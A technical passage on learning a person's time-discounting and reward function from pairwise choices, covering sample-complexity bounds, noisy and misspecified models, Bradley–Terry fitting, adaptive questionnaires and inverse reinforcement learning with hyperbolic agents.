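The horizon matters again once the learner uses its estimate for predictions. Daily discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99 differ by 0.01, but they make a payment of 100 in 100 days worth 13 and 37 today, respectively. With Chase and Prasad's random roots and T = 365, two overseers with discount factors this close disagree on almost exactly half the questions. The error in the weight δ^t can be up to t times the error in δ. Estimating the weight of a payment 364 days away to within 0.01 may therefore take nine more answers, for a total of 16. In general, the horizon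 adds about log₂ T answers to log₂(1/ε) rather than multiplying it.

### What noise does to the search

Binary search relies on every answer being right, because a wrong answer permanently confines the search to the wrong half of the range. If the overseer in the table waits at the fourth question by mistake, the final estimate will be above 0.8125 whatever the later answers are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with amounts as values, the overseer gives each of the first three answers in the table at least 99% of the time, the fourth and fifth 78% and 87% of the time, and the last two only 58% and 62% of the time. The overseer gives all seven answers in just 24% of searches.

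The learner can repeat its questions, but it then needs many more answers to estimate δ accurately. Suppose it is testing whether δ is above or below some value, and the true δ is a small distance η above it. The two options then differ in value by 100η, so the overseer waits with a probability of about 1/2 + 25η. Over n answers, the observed share of choices to wait varies by about 1/(2√n) by chance, and this variation has to be well below 25η to distinguish the answers from coin flips. The number of answers needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/η². For 95% confidence, it takes about 15 answers at η = 0.01 and about 1,500 at η = 0.001, where a search without noise would need ten.

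In the model, paying ten times as much widens the gap in value tenfold and cuts the number of answers needed by a factor of 100. With people, larger payments may also change the discount function being measured. *A Computer Adaptive Measure of Delay Discounting* (Mahalingam, Palkovics and colleagues, 2018) cites a series of experiments in which participants discounted small rewards more steeply than large ones.

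### Adaptive questionnaires with people

Mahalingam and colleagues built a questionnaire that runs a binary search over percentiles of the indifference points found in an earlier sample of 4,190 people. At each new delay, the search starts from the participant's result at the previous one. They compared this adaptive questionnaire with a conventional one in two groups of American online workers. The 269 people in the first group answered 26 adaptive questions on average and 60 conventional ones, and the two estimates of their discounting had a correlation of 0.90. The 313 people in the second group answered 27 and 40, and the correlation was 0.83. Each indifference point took between six and seven questions, about as many as in the worked example.

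Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, used adaptive design optimisation, a method that allows for mistakes. The computer keeps a probability distribution over k and over how consistently the participant chooses. After each choice, it updates the distribution and selects the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. A wrong answer shifts the estimate without permanently ruling out any value.

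Participants chose between $800 later and a smaller amount now. Ahn and colleagues measured test–retest reliability as the agreement between estimates from two sessions, where 1 means the estimates were identical. For comparison, the students and patients also completed a staircase procedure, which takes 42 choices. At each of seven delays, it adjusts the immediate amount in steps that are successively halved.

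| Participants | Reliability, adaptive | Adaptive questions needed to reach 0.9 | Reliability, staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 students, first visit | 0.961 | 7 | 0.903 |
| Same students, a month later | 0.982 | 6 | 0.946 |
| 35 patients with substance use disorders | 0.973 | 11 | 0.892 |
| 808 online workers | 0.965 | 11 | not tested |

These figures come from comparing sessions on the same day. Between the students' two visits, reliability levelled off at around 0.8 within ten questions. More questions would not have raised it, which suggests that the students' discounting, or their way of answering, changed in the month between visits. The reliabilities also exclude the participants with the noisiest choices, whose estimates were unusually uncertain, including 71 of the online workers.

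The most informative questions are often the hardest to answer, because the participant is nearly indifferent between the options. Ahn and colleagues warn that a run of these questions can frustrate and tire people, so they mixed in easy ones.

Two methods of questioning can predict people's answers about equally well and still give different parameter estimates. In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013) fitted quasi-hyperbolic discounting with logistic errors. They gave 150 people 20 adaptive questions and another 146 people 75 fixed ones. They used the fitted parameters to predict each person's answers to eight other questions, which asked for the amount that would make the person indifferent between two dates. These questions involved rewards of $10, $30 and $100, and for the median participant the predictions were off by about $17 on average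 with either method. The adaptive questions took 2.4 minutes and the fixed ones took 4.0. The average discount rates corresponded to monthly discount factors of 0.81 with the adaptive questions and 0.90 with the fixed ones.

Adaptive questions also give people a reason to answer dishonestly. In the binary search above, every decision to wait raises the next immediate offer, so a participant who expects to actually receive one of the chosen options could gain by feigning patience at first. Toubia and colleagues describe one remedy, in which the experimenter picks the question that will count from all possible questions before the first one is asked, and asks it at the end if it hasn't come up.

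The method also works outside the laboratory. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) used adaptive questions in a representative survey of 2,000 Americans with real incentives. Its estimates of time and risk preferences were more accurate and more stable over time than those from established methods, and took less time to collect. Clinical researchers also use adaptive questionnaires. *Delay discounting correlates with depression but does not predict relapse* (2026) combined one with a fixed 27-item questionnaire to make the measurement more reliable.

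### Searching within the wrong family

A search within one family of discount functions always returns a parameter, even if the family is wrong. One example is the shortest questionnaire, which Koffarnus and Bickel (2014) introduced in *A 5-trial adjusting delay discounting task* and which takes less than a minute. *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population* (2026) used it with a choice between 50,000 yen now and 100,000 yen later. The first question sets the delay at three weeks, and four more adjust it to find the delay at which the later reward loses half its value. The test then calculates k as 1 divided by that delay, which assumes hyperbolic discounting.

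Suppose the delay turns out to be 30 days. A hyperbolic function with k = 1/30 and an exponential function with a daily δ of 0.977 both fit the five answers perfectly, but $100 in a year is worth $7.60 now under the hyperbolic function and two cents under the exponential one.

High test–retest reliability doesn't show that the formula is right, because a second session can repeat the error of the first. Adaptive design can even hide the error. Ahn and colleagues found that their algorithm often settled quickly on a small region of similar questions, which leaves few answers elsewhere that could contradict the hyperbolic formula. A wrong formula may also be harder to notice than a cap on k that is too low. The researchers had capped k at 0.1 for the first 15 patients, and they raised the cap to 1 for the rest because some estimates ended up exactly at 0.1.

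To test the family, the learner has to ask questions for which the candidate families predict different choices. In the 30-day example, $100 in 60 days is worth $25 now under the exponential function and $33 under the hyperbolic one. Offering $29 now instead would distinguish them in one question if the overseer made no mistakes. A more general check is to search for the indifference point at each of several delays. *Delay discounting predicts COVID-19 vaccine booster willingness* (2025) did this with six choices at each of seven delays, from a week to ten years. This gives seven indifference points that don't depend on any formula, but it takes 42 choices instead of five.

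The learner can also choose each question based on the answers to earlier ones. In *On the functional form of temporal discounting*, Cavagnaro (2016) proposed adaptive design optimisation for comparing discount models as well as fitting them, and tested it in simulations and with people. This method can identify the best of the formulas it compares, but it will still select one even if the right formula is not among them.

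## Noisy choices and the wrong discount family

Overseers make mistakes, and nobody can be sure in advance which formula their discounting follows. The learner in Chase and Prasad's theorem returns a discount function that fits every observed choice, but either problem can mean that no function in its family does. The learner can instead return the function that fits the most choices. That function will be close to the best in the family, but even the best may be a bad model.

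### What survives when no model fits

Agnostic PAC learning makes no assumption about where the answers come from. L* stands for the lowest error rate of any model in the family. The learner succeeds if its own error rate is at most L* + ε. As Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, states, success with probability 1 − p takes a number of answers of order

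m ≈ (V + log(1/p))/ε².

The learner only has to pick the model with the fewest mistakes. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), Michel Talagrand in 1994 removed an extra factor of log(1/ε) from earlier bounds by Vapnik and Chervonenkis and by David Haussler. For exponential and hyperbolic discounting, the learner can find the best-fitting parameter by testing one value from each interval between roots, as before, and counting the mistakes.

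A Family in which δ can take only 100 values shows why ε is now squared. If the overseer is exponential and never slips, a single wrong prediction rules out a value of δ, and ln(100/p)/ε answers are enough to rule out every value with an error rate above ε. With ε and p at 0.05, that is 153 answers. If the overseer sometimes slips, one wrong prediction no longer rules out a value, so the learner has to compare observed error rates, which vary by chance. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that all 100 observed rates are within ε/2 of the true ones after 2·ln(200/p)/ε² answers, which is 6,636 for the same ε and p. Halving ε roughly doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

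The extra cost is small if the best model is nearly perfect. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner that needs a number of answers of order

(V + log(1/p))·(L*/ε² + 1/ε),

and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. At ε = 0.05, an L* of 1% raises the second bracket by a fifth compared with a perfect model, and an L* of 30% makes it seven times as large. Simply picking the model with the fewest mistakes is slightly worse than this when L* is small. Hanneke (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, showed that any learner restricted to members of the family loses a factor of √ln(1/L*) in accuracy, which is about 2 at L* = 1%.

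Slips and a wrong family both contribute to L*, but they affect learning very differently. If an overseer who discounts exponentially has a 20% chance of answering any question wrongly, the true δ has an error rate of 20%. Any δ that predicts different choices has a higher error rate, so the learner still finds a good discount function. If the family is wrong, L* also includes an approximation error that more answers can't remove.

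### How bad the best model can be

Take a hyperbolic overseer with k = 1, so that D(t) = 1/(1 + t), who makes no mistakes.

| Question | Value of the sooner payment | Value of the later payment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now or 15 after one period | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 10 after ten periods or 15 after eleven | 0.91 | 1.25 | 15 |
| 10 after one period or 14 after two | 5 | 4.67 | 10 |
| 10 after ten periods or 14 after eleven | 0.91 | 1.17 | 14 |

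An exponential model predicts the same choice in both questions about 10 and 15, which is to wait if δ is above 2/3 and not to wait if δ is below 2/3. If the two questions are equally common, every exponential model is wrong half the time. Even with a million answers, a learner estimates δ to be above or below 2/3 according to which question happened to come up more often.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting can fit these two choices. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, for example, the 15 is worth 9.45 when the 10 is available now, but delaying both payments by ten periods makes the 15 more attractive. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting cannot fit the two choices between 10 and 14. Both payments are delayed in both questions, so β cancels and the model predicts waiting in both or in neither, depending on whether δ is above 5/7. If these are the only two questions and they come up equally often, the model's error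 rate is one half.

A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting can fail in the same way when the overseer discounts exponentially. If δ = 0.8, the overseer prefers 13 next period to 10 now, but prefers 10 after ten periods to 12 after eleven. A hyperbolic model predicts the first choice only if k is below 0.3, and with any such k it wrongly predicts that the overseer will wait for the 12.

The best model can even be worse than a coin flip. The overseer with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) makes these three choices:

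- 100 now rather than 190 after one period
- 106 after twenty periods rather than 100 after nineteen
- 149 after four periods rather than 52 after three and 100 after five

An exponential model predicts the choice of 100 only if δ is below 0.53, the choice of 149 only if δ is between 0.56 and 0.93, and the choice of 106 only if δ is above 0.94. No δ therefore predicts more than one of these choices. If the three questions are equally common, L* is two thirds, and a learner that reaches it fully satisfies the agnostic guarantee.

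The reason is that 1/(1 + t) is the average of δ^t over all δ from 0 to 1, so this overseer values every plan at the average of the values that exponential overseers with those discount factors would give it. The impatient ones determine the choice about an immediate payment, and the patient ones determine the choice about payments twenty periods away.

The approximation error depends on the questions as well as the overseer. If every question offered 20 now or 15 next period, an exponential model could predict this overseer perfectly.

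Slips make a wrong family harder to notice. In the example with 10 and 15, the best exponential model is wrong 50% of the time and the true hyperbolic model is never wrong. If the overseer slips on 20% of questions, the exponential model is still wrong 50% of the time, but the hyperbolic model is wrong 20% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 50 to 30 percentage points. At a slip rate of 40%, the gap is only 10 points. Asking the same question several times can help distinguish slips from a wrong family, because random slips produce different answers, while a wrong family mispredicts the same answer every time.

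### Fitting several families at once

A learner that doesn't know the family can fit all three and keep whichever discount function makes the fewest mistakes. Without slips, the earlier figure of 1,432 choices is still enough. A union of families can produce at most the sum of the answer patterns each family produces. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting includes exponential discounting, so we only need to add the hyperbolic patterns to the quasi-hyperbolic region count. For 16 questions at T = 365, that makes 43,577 + 5,825 = 49,402 patterns, which is fewer than the 65,536 needed to shatter the questions. The union therefore has a VC dimension of at most 15, the same limit as for quasi-hyperbolic discounting alone. (Chase and Prasad's looser count gives 16.)

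The learner can relax other assumptions in the same way. Suppose the overseer values an amount of money x at x^a, rather than in proportion to x, and the learner tries 100 values of the exponent a. For each a, the difference in value between two plans is still a polynomial in δ, so the number of patterns is at most 100 times as large as before. For exponential discounting at T = 365, this raises the limit on V from 12 to 19 and the sufficient number of choices from 992 to 1,272. A grid of M values adds about log₂ M to this limit. If the true exponent lies between two values on the grid, some approximation error remains, but a finer grid reduces it and raises the limit only slightly.

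### Which other discount functions are cheap to add

Chase and Prasad's theorem covers weights that are known polynomials in one hidden parameter. Even with polynomials of degree 10,000, V is at most 17. For weights that are not polynomials, they suggest using Taylor approximations, which can mispredict choices between plans of nearly equal value.

The root count has a counterpart for several hidden parameters. By a theorem that Hugh Warren proved in 1968, n polynomials of degree d in v unknowns have at most (4edn/v)^v patterns of signs, if n is at least v. V therefore still grows with the logarithm of T when the number of parameters is fixed. For example, an overseer might discount with a mixture of two exponential functions,

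D(t) = w·δ₁^t + (1 − w)·δ₂^t,

with all three parameters unknown. At T = 365, V is at most 47, compared with 364 for unrestricted discounting.

The generalized hyperbola, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)^a, is a harder case. If a is a known whole number, clearing the denominators gives a polynomial in k, as it did for a = 1. For other exponents there is no such polynomial, but the number of roots is still at most T − 1. With z = 1/k, the overseer's comparison has the same sign as

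f(0)/z^a + f(1)/(z + 1)^a + … + f(T−1)/(z + T − 1)^a.

Multiplying by z^a turns the first term into a constant, and differentiating removes it. Apart from a positive factor, the result is a sum of the same form with one fewer term and the exponent a + 1. By Rolle's theorem, differentiating reduces the number of roots by at most one. Repeating the step until one term is left, which has no roots, shows that the original sum has at most T − 1 roots.

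For any fixed a, the generalized hyperbola is therefore no harder to learn than the ordinary one. A grid of 100 exponents again gives a V of at most 19 at T = 365. If k and a can both take any value, the weights are not polynomials in the two parameters, and the argument gives only the general limit of T − 1. The full family may still be easy to learn, but counting polynomial roots can't prove it.

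Unrestricted discounting includes every one of these functions that decreases, so it has no approximation error for an overseer who uses one. But it needs far more data. Suppose for illustration that limited data adds exactly √(V/m) to the error rate. If the best exponential model has an error rate 5 percentage points higher than the best unrestricted one, the exponential family gives better predictions until m reaches about 98,000.

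None of these families helps if a person doesn't value a plan as a weighted sum of its payoffs. For instance, someone who likes payments to rise over time may value a payment differently depending on the one before it. Experiments have found this and other departures from the standard model.

### Recovering the preference itself

A low error rate doesn't guarantee that the learner has found the overseer's true preferences. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, give conditions under which it does. In their statistical model, an experimenter draws pairs of options at random, and a person chooses the preferred option with a probability above one half. This probability can vary from pair to pair in any way, and the experimenter doesn't need to know it. Their Kemeny-minimizing estimator picks the preference in the assumed class that contradicts the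 fewest choices, which is the same rule the agnostic learner above follows.

They prove that the estimate converges to the true preference as the number of choices grows, if the true preference belongs to the class. The random pairs must be able to come from anywhere in the space of options, and must almost never leave the person indifferent. The class itself must meet two conditions:

- Preferences are locally strict. If a person likes x at least as much as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict. This rules out whole regions of indifference.
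- The class is closed, so that a sequence of preferences in it can't converge to one outside it. Otherwise the estimates could fit more and more data while approaching a preference that isn't the person's.

Convergence alone doesn't determine how many choices are enough. For preference classes with a finite VC dimension, Chambers and colleagues prove that a number of choices of order ln(1/p)/r(η)² brings the estimate within η of the truth. Here r(η) is the smallest difference between the share of choices that agree with the true preference and the share that agree with any preference at least η away from it. The larger r(η) is, the easier a wrong preference is to detect from the data.

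In the example with a choice between x now and y next period, suppose x/y is uniformly distributed and the overseer answers 20% of questions wrongly. A discount factor that is off by η predicts the wrong choice on a share η of the questions. On those questions, the true δ agrees with 80% of the answers and the wrong one agrees with 20%, so r(η) = 0.6η and the bound grows in proportion to 1/η². But under the Bradley–Terry model, answers near the point of indifference are almost random. If y is always 100, r(η) is about 25η² for small η, and the bound grows in proportion to 1/η⁴. The earlier search needed only about 1/η² questions because a learner that writes its own questions can repeat the informative ones.

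In their example of choice over time, a person consumes a good at several dates. The value of a plan is the sum of δ_i·v(x_i), where x_i is the amount consumed at date i, δ_i is a separate weight for each date, and v turns amounts into value. The weights don't have to follow a formula, and v can be any curve whose slope stays between two positive limits. This class satisfies the conditions, so the estimates converge.

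This class has no rate of convergence because its VC dimension is infinite. Suppose two dates have equal weight, and a person can choose either c at both dates or c − 1 at one and c + 1 at the other. Their choice depends on whether v bends downwards or upwards at c. Since v can bend either way at each of any number of well-separated amounts, the class can shatter arbitrarily large sets of these questions. If v is known, the VC dimension V is again at most T − 1 and the rate applies.

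Chambers and colleagues also consider a much larger class of preferences, which assumes little more than that people prefer more of the good and prefer it sooner, so a plan must be better than another if its running total is higher at every date. With this class, the experimenter can test exponential discounting without assuming it. If the person discounts exponentially, the estimates converge to an exponential preference, so convergence to anything else shows that the hypothesis is wrong. This avoids the main danger of searching within one family, but the result is about unlimited data, so the experimenter can't use it to decide when to stop.

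Recovering a numerical utility can require even more data. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) measure the utility of an option with d components by the constant amount that would be equally good. For a plan, this is the same payment at each of d dates. If utility changes smoothly enough, their bound on the number of choices grows in proportion to V/η^(2d), where η is the largest error allowed in utility. Halving η multiplies the bound by 16 for two dates and by about a million for ten. The result also requires the probability of a correct choice to stay above some level higher than one half, and Bradley–Terry choices don't meet this condition near indifference.

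### When the person's decision rule is unknown

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies a similar problem in which the person's method of deciding may be flawed. In one example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c. A doctor who uses all the information treats anyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least c. The learner estimates c from the patients' data and the doctor's decisions.

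This is the threshold problem again, with c in place of δ. Estimating c to within ε takes ln(2/p)/(p_c·ε) decisions, where p_c is the density of patients whose probability of a heart attack is close to c. With p_c = 1 and ε = p = 0.05, that is 74 decisions, as before. If the probability is always 0 or 1, no number of decisions reveals c.

Now suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and chooses the best rule based on those two measurements. If the learner knows this, the same formula applies, with the probability of a heart attack replaced by a version based on the restricted rules. If the learner knows only that the doctor uses one of several classes of rules, Laidlaw and Russell's bound becomes, up to logarithmic factors,

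(α/ε + 1/ε²)·(V + log(1/p))/p_c,

where V is the VC dimension of the union of all the classes. The doctor in this model never slips, so the 1/ε² has a different source from the one in the agnostic bound. Two classes can produce almost the same decisions with different values of c, so the learner has to predict the decisions much more accurately than it needs to know c.

The number α comes from a smoothness condition. Roughly, the condition requires that if another class can nearly reproduce the doctor's decisions, it can also nearly reproduce the decisions the doctor would make with a slightly different c. Without a condition like this, c can be impossible to identify even from unlimited data.

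For discounting, the classes would be the exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic families, whose union has a V of at most 15. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because it relies on c having the same meaning in every class of rules, and the hyperbolic k has no exact counterpart in the exponential family. A learner would first have to choose a quantity that all the families share, such as the present value of a payment due in one year. The bound also assumes that the doctor's class is on the learner's list. If it isn't, the estimate of c may be wrong however much data there is, as can happen when a learner fits the wrong discount function.

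### What a misspecified Bradley–Terry model converges to

Most reward learners don't minimise the number of mistakes. They fit the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, the method described earlier that makes the observed choices as probable as possible. If people's choices follow that model and the true reward function is among the candidates, the fitted choice probabilities converge to the true ones. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what happens in general. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood finds the reward function that minimises the sum, over all pairs of options, of

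(how often the pair is compared) × (w·ln(w/q) + (1 − w)·ln((1 − w)/(1 − q))).

Here w is the true probability that people prefer the first option in the pair, and q is the model's estimate of it. The second factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q = w and grows as they move apart. If some reward function makes q equal to w for every pair, it minimises the sum whatever the frequencies are. Otherwise the model has to fit some pairs badly, and the frequencies determine which ones.

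Suppose, for example, that the overseer with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) chooses between two payments with probability proportional to their discounted values. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is the logarithm of discounted value. The overseer then waits one period for 15, rather than taking 10 now, with probability 7.5/17.5, or 43%. With ten periods added to both delays, the probability of waiting is 58%. An exponential model predicts the same probability, 15δ/(10 + 15δ), for both questions. Maximum likelihood sets it to the overall share of choices to wait, which depends on how often each question is asked.

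| Share of questions with an immediate payment | Fitted probability of waiting | Fitted δ | Implied value now of 100 after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 44% | 0.53 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.86 | 23 |
| 0% | 58% | 0.92 | 42 |

The overseer values the payment of 100 at 9.1. All the rows assume unlimited data from the same person, so they differ only because the questions differ. Each value of δ therefore depends on the questionnaire as much as on the person, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

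In this example, the Bradley–Terry model is right but the set of reward functions is too narrow. The model can also be wrong, in which case no reward function fits. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model were consistent with the first and last rates, people would prefer A to C about 83% of the time. If all three pairs are compared equally often, maximum likelihood ranks the options by their average win rate, which puts B first, even though people choose A over B more often than not. If A and B are compared more than 2.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, A comes first.

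The ranking with B first also mispredicts more choices when the pairs are equally common, 40% compared with 36.7% for the ranking A, B, C. The agnostic guarantee applies to the model with the fewest mistakes, so it doesn't carry over to a model fitted by maximum likelihood, even one from the same family.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with three options, in which the fitted model ranks B above A although the person would judge A best on reflection. When all the choice probabilities are close to one half, the fit is approximately a weighted least-squares fit to the log odds of the choices, with each pair again weighted by its frequency.

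One remedy is to weight every pair equally, so that the result no longer depends on how often people compared each pair. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does this by defining scores as the unweighted least-squares fit to the log odds. But this fit can still rank the options wrongly. In the example with A, B and C, it also puts B first.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem on artificial data with 16 items. They generated one set of comparisons from a Bradley–Terry model. They generated another from choice probabilities that no Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, but to which the first model is the closest Bradley–Terry fit. They then trained small neural networks on each set.

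| Comparisons | Average error in predicted probability, Bradley–Terry data | Average error in predicted probability, other data |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

With both datasets, the fitted scores approached the same target as the number of comparisons grew. The difference of almost four points that remained at the largest sample size reflects the approximation error.

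The error can be larger on pairs unlike those in the training data. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the error in score differences includes a misspecification term divided by a quantity they call connectivity. This term grows as connectivity falls, and connectivity is low if two reward functions can nearly agree on the pairs people compared but disagree widely on the pairs that matter later.

They also measured connectivity on real data. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on responses from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the correct answers. The model trained on UltraFeedback predicted 82% of the test comparisons correctly. Two datasets that focus on safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had the lowest connectivity to the test data, and models trained on them reached 74% and 75%. The fourth dataset,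 SHP, had the highest connectivity but the smallest score differences between responses, and its model reached 78%.

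## When the reward is unknown as well

A reward learner has to use the same comparisons to learn both what each event is worth to the overseer and how the overseer discounts future events. This raises the number of comparisons it needs, though not by much if the reward has a simple form. The bigger difficulty is that a change in the reward can offset a change in the discount function, so a learner may predict every answer correctly and still be wrong about both.

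### How many more choices the learner needs

Suppose each step of a trajectory has q features that the learner can measure, such as the distance a car covers, the fuel it burns and the number of times it brakes hard. The reward for a step is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights w₁, …, w_q. If g_j(t) is the difference between two trajectories in feature j at step t, the overseer picks the first trajectory when

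Σ D(t)·(w₁g₁(t) + … + w_q g_q(t)) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all T steps. With exponential discounting, the left side is a polynomial of degree T in q + 1 unknowns, namely the weights and δ. By Warren's theorem, n questions produce at most (4eTn/(q + 1))^(q+1) patterns of answers, so V is at most of order q·log T. For ten features and 365 daily steps, the limit is 175.

Warren's theorem covers polynomials of any kind, and a count that uses the special form of these ones gives a much lower limit. For a fixed δ, each question divides the q-dimensional space of weights in two, with a flat boundary through the origin. All the weights in a region between the boundaries give the same n answers. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are at most 2·[C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, q−1)] regions. As δ changes, the boundaries tilt. Any q of them normally meet only at the origin,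 and a new region can open up only when q of them meet along a line. This happens at the roots of a determinant, which is a polynomial in δ of degree at most q(T − 1). Each root adds at most two regions, one on either side of the origin. Leaving ties aside, the number of patterns is therefore at most

2·[C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, q−1)] + 2q(T − 1)·C(n, q).

T appears only once, as a factor, so its logarithm is added to the number of features rather than multiplied by it, and V is of order q + log T. For ten features and 365 steps, V is between 21 and 44. Twelve of the 21 questions behind the lower bound come from the earlier lower bound, with all payoffs in the first feature. The other nine each ask whether the overseer wants more of one of the remaining features now, which depends only on the sign of that feature's weight. The same limits hold for hyperbolic discounting, because clearing the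 denominators again leaves polynomials of degree T − 1.

With ε and p at 0.05, the earlier formula shows that this count makes about 5,200 choices enough to learn ten weights and δ together. If δ is already known, about 4,200 are enough, and if the reward is already known, 992 are. Most of the choices are therefore needed to learn the reward.

With unrestricted discounting, there are 374 unknowns, ten for the reward and 364 for the later periods, and the polynomials have degree 2. Warren's theorem then limits V to about 2,700. The same construction as before, with the 364 questions about neighbouring days, shows that V is at least 373, so V is of order q + T.

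If the reward function is a large neural network, it is much more complex than the discount function. Common types of network have a VC dimension at least on the order of their number of weights. If the network has a million weights, δ adds one more unknown, and even unrestricted discounting over a year adds only 364. Assuming a formula for the discount function therefore saves almost no data in the worst case. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than such limits suggest, so the limits are a poor guide to how many comparisons a real reward model needs.

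### When comparisons cannot separate reward from discounting

Suppose each feature only ever occurs at one date, with feature j at date t_j. The difference in value between two trajectories is then

w₁D(t₁)g₁ + … + w_qD(t_q)g_q.

If we replace D with any other discount function D′ and each w_j with w_j·D(t_j)/D′(t_j), every term stays the same, so we cannot tell the two versions apart however many comparisons we collect.

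For example, an overseer compares study programmes that require effort in week 0 and improve an exam result in week 10. The overseer has a weekly δ of 0.9 and values the improvement at 100, so it is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9 at the start. A learner that assumes no discounting and assigns the improvement a value of 34.9 predicts all of the overseer's choices between these programmes correctly. If a new programme required effort valued at −50 in week 0 and delivered the same improvement in week 2, the overseer would accept it, because the improvement would be worth 100 × 0.9² = 81 at the start. The learner would predict a refusal, because it would still assign the improvement a value of 34.9.

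The learner can avoid this if the same feature occurs at different dates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of preferring one unit of feature j at date t to nothing are w_jD(t). Dividing the log odds for one date by those for another gives the ratio of the two discount weights, whatever w_j is. One feature at two dates is enough to find δ or k. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting requires three dates, such as now and the next two periods, because the learner has to find both βδ and δ. Under unrestricted discounting, features that occur at more than one date have to link all T dates.

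All of this assumes that, apart from discounting, a feature is worth the same whenever it occurs. That would be false for champagne if the person values it more on a birthday than on other days.

### What behaviour reveals

Much of the theory on this problem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward function that would explain what a person does. The data are the person's policy, which is the probability of each action in each state. The learner also needs a behavioural model of how the person's reward function produces that policy, and most such models assume exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies what the learner can infer from decision-makers, or agents, who discount in other ways.

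In their main example, an agent with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying, it can exercise or go home, and after exercising it gets the benefits. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits and 0 for going home. At the start, the best plan is to buy and exercise, which is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent has bought the membership, going home is better, because exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1.

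The best policy is clear with exponential discounting, but here it depends on how the agent deals with its own change of preference.

| Agent | How it decides | What it does | Value judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | keeps to the plan that was best at the start | buys and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | takes the first step of the plan that looks best now, and expects to follow the rest | buys, then goes home | −1 |
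| Sophisticated | predicts its later choices and takes the best action given those | goes home without buying | 0 |

A learner that assumes exponential discounting would wrongly infer that the naive agent doesn't mind paying for a membership. If going home is worth 0, buying a membership and then leaving makes sense only if buying is itself worth at least 0.

A resolute agent may also act differently in the same state at different times. Suppose that in some state it can take a reward of 2 immediately or 3 one step later. If it starts in that state, it takes the 2, since the 3 is worth only 1.5. If it arrives after two steps, it waits for the 3, because it still measures delay from the start, which makes the 2 worth 2/3 and the 3 worth 3/4. Naive and sophisticated agents measure delay from the present, so their arrival time doesn't affect their choice.

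Skalse and Abate then add noise, so that an agent chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value. From this behaviour, a learner can infer the differences in value between the actions in each state, but not their overall level. For naive and sophisticated agents, they prove that a second reward function produces the same policy if and only if it changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, which can differ from state to state. The proof assumes that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, because a sum of hyperbolic weights grows without limit.

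This ambiguity matters because reward functions that fit the same behaviour can lead to different decisions elsewhere, as their Theorem 8 shows. For any two discount functions that differ at some delay an episode can reach, there is an environment in which every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. If the second is exponential, the counterpart can even have a different optimal policy.

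In their environment, the agent either stops at once or passes through a chain of states. Suppose the agent has D(t) = 1/(1 + t), and we add 10 to the reward for stopping and 100 to a reward nine steps along the chain. Since D(9) = 1/10, both options gain 10 in discounted value and the agent behaves as before. If the agent instead discounts exponentially with δ = 0.5, stopping gains 10 and continuing gains about 0.2. Large enough additions in the same ratio would reverse any preference this exponential agent had for continuing.

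Theorem 8 guarantees this problem in only one specially built environment. Theorem 9 covers every environment in which the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end, but it requires the two discount functions to give the next step different weights. It therefore applies to D(t) = 1/(1 + t) paired with δ = 0.9, but not with δ = 0.5, because then both weights are one half. For example, the proof can add 10 to the reward for entering a state and subtract 20 from the reward for leaving it one step later. After discounting, these changes cancel for the hyperbolic agent but add up to −8 with δ = 0.9.

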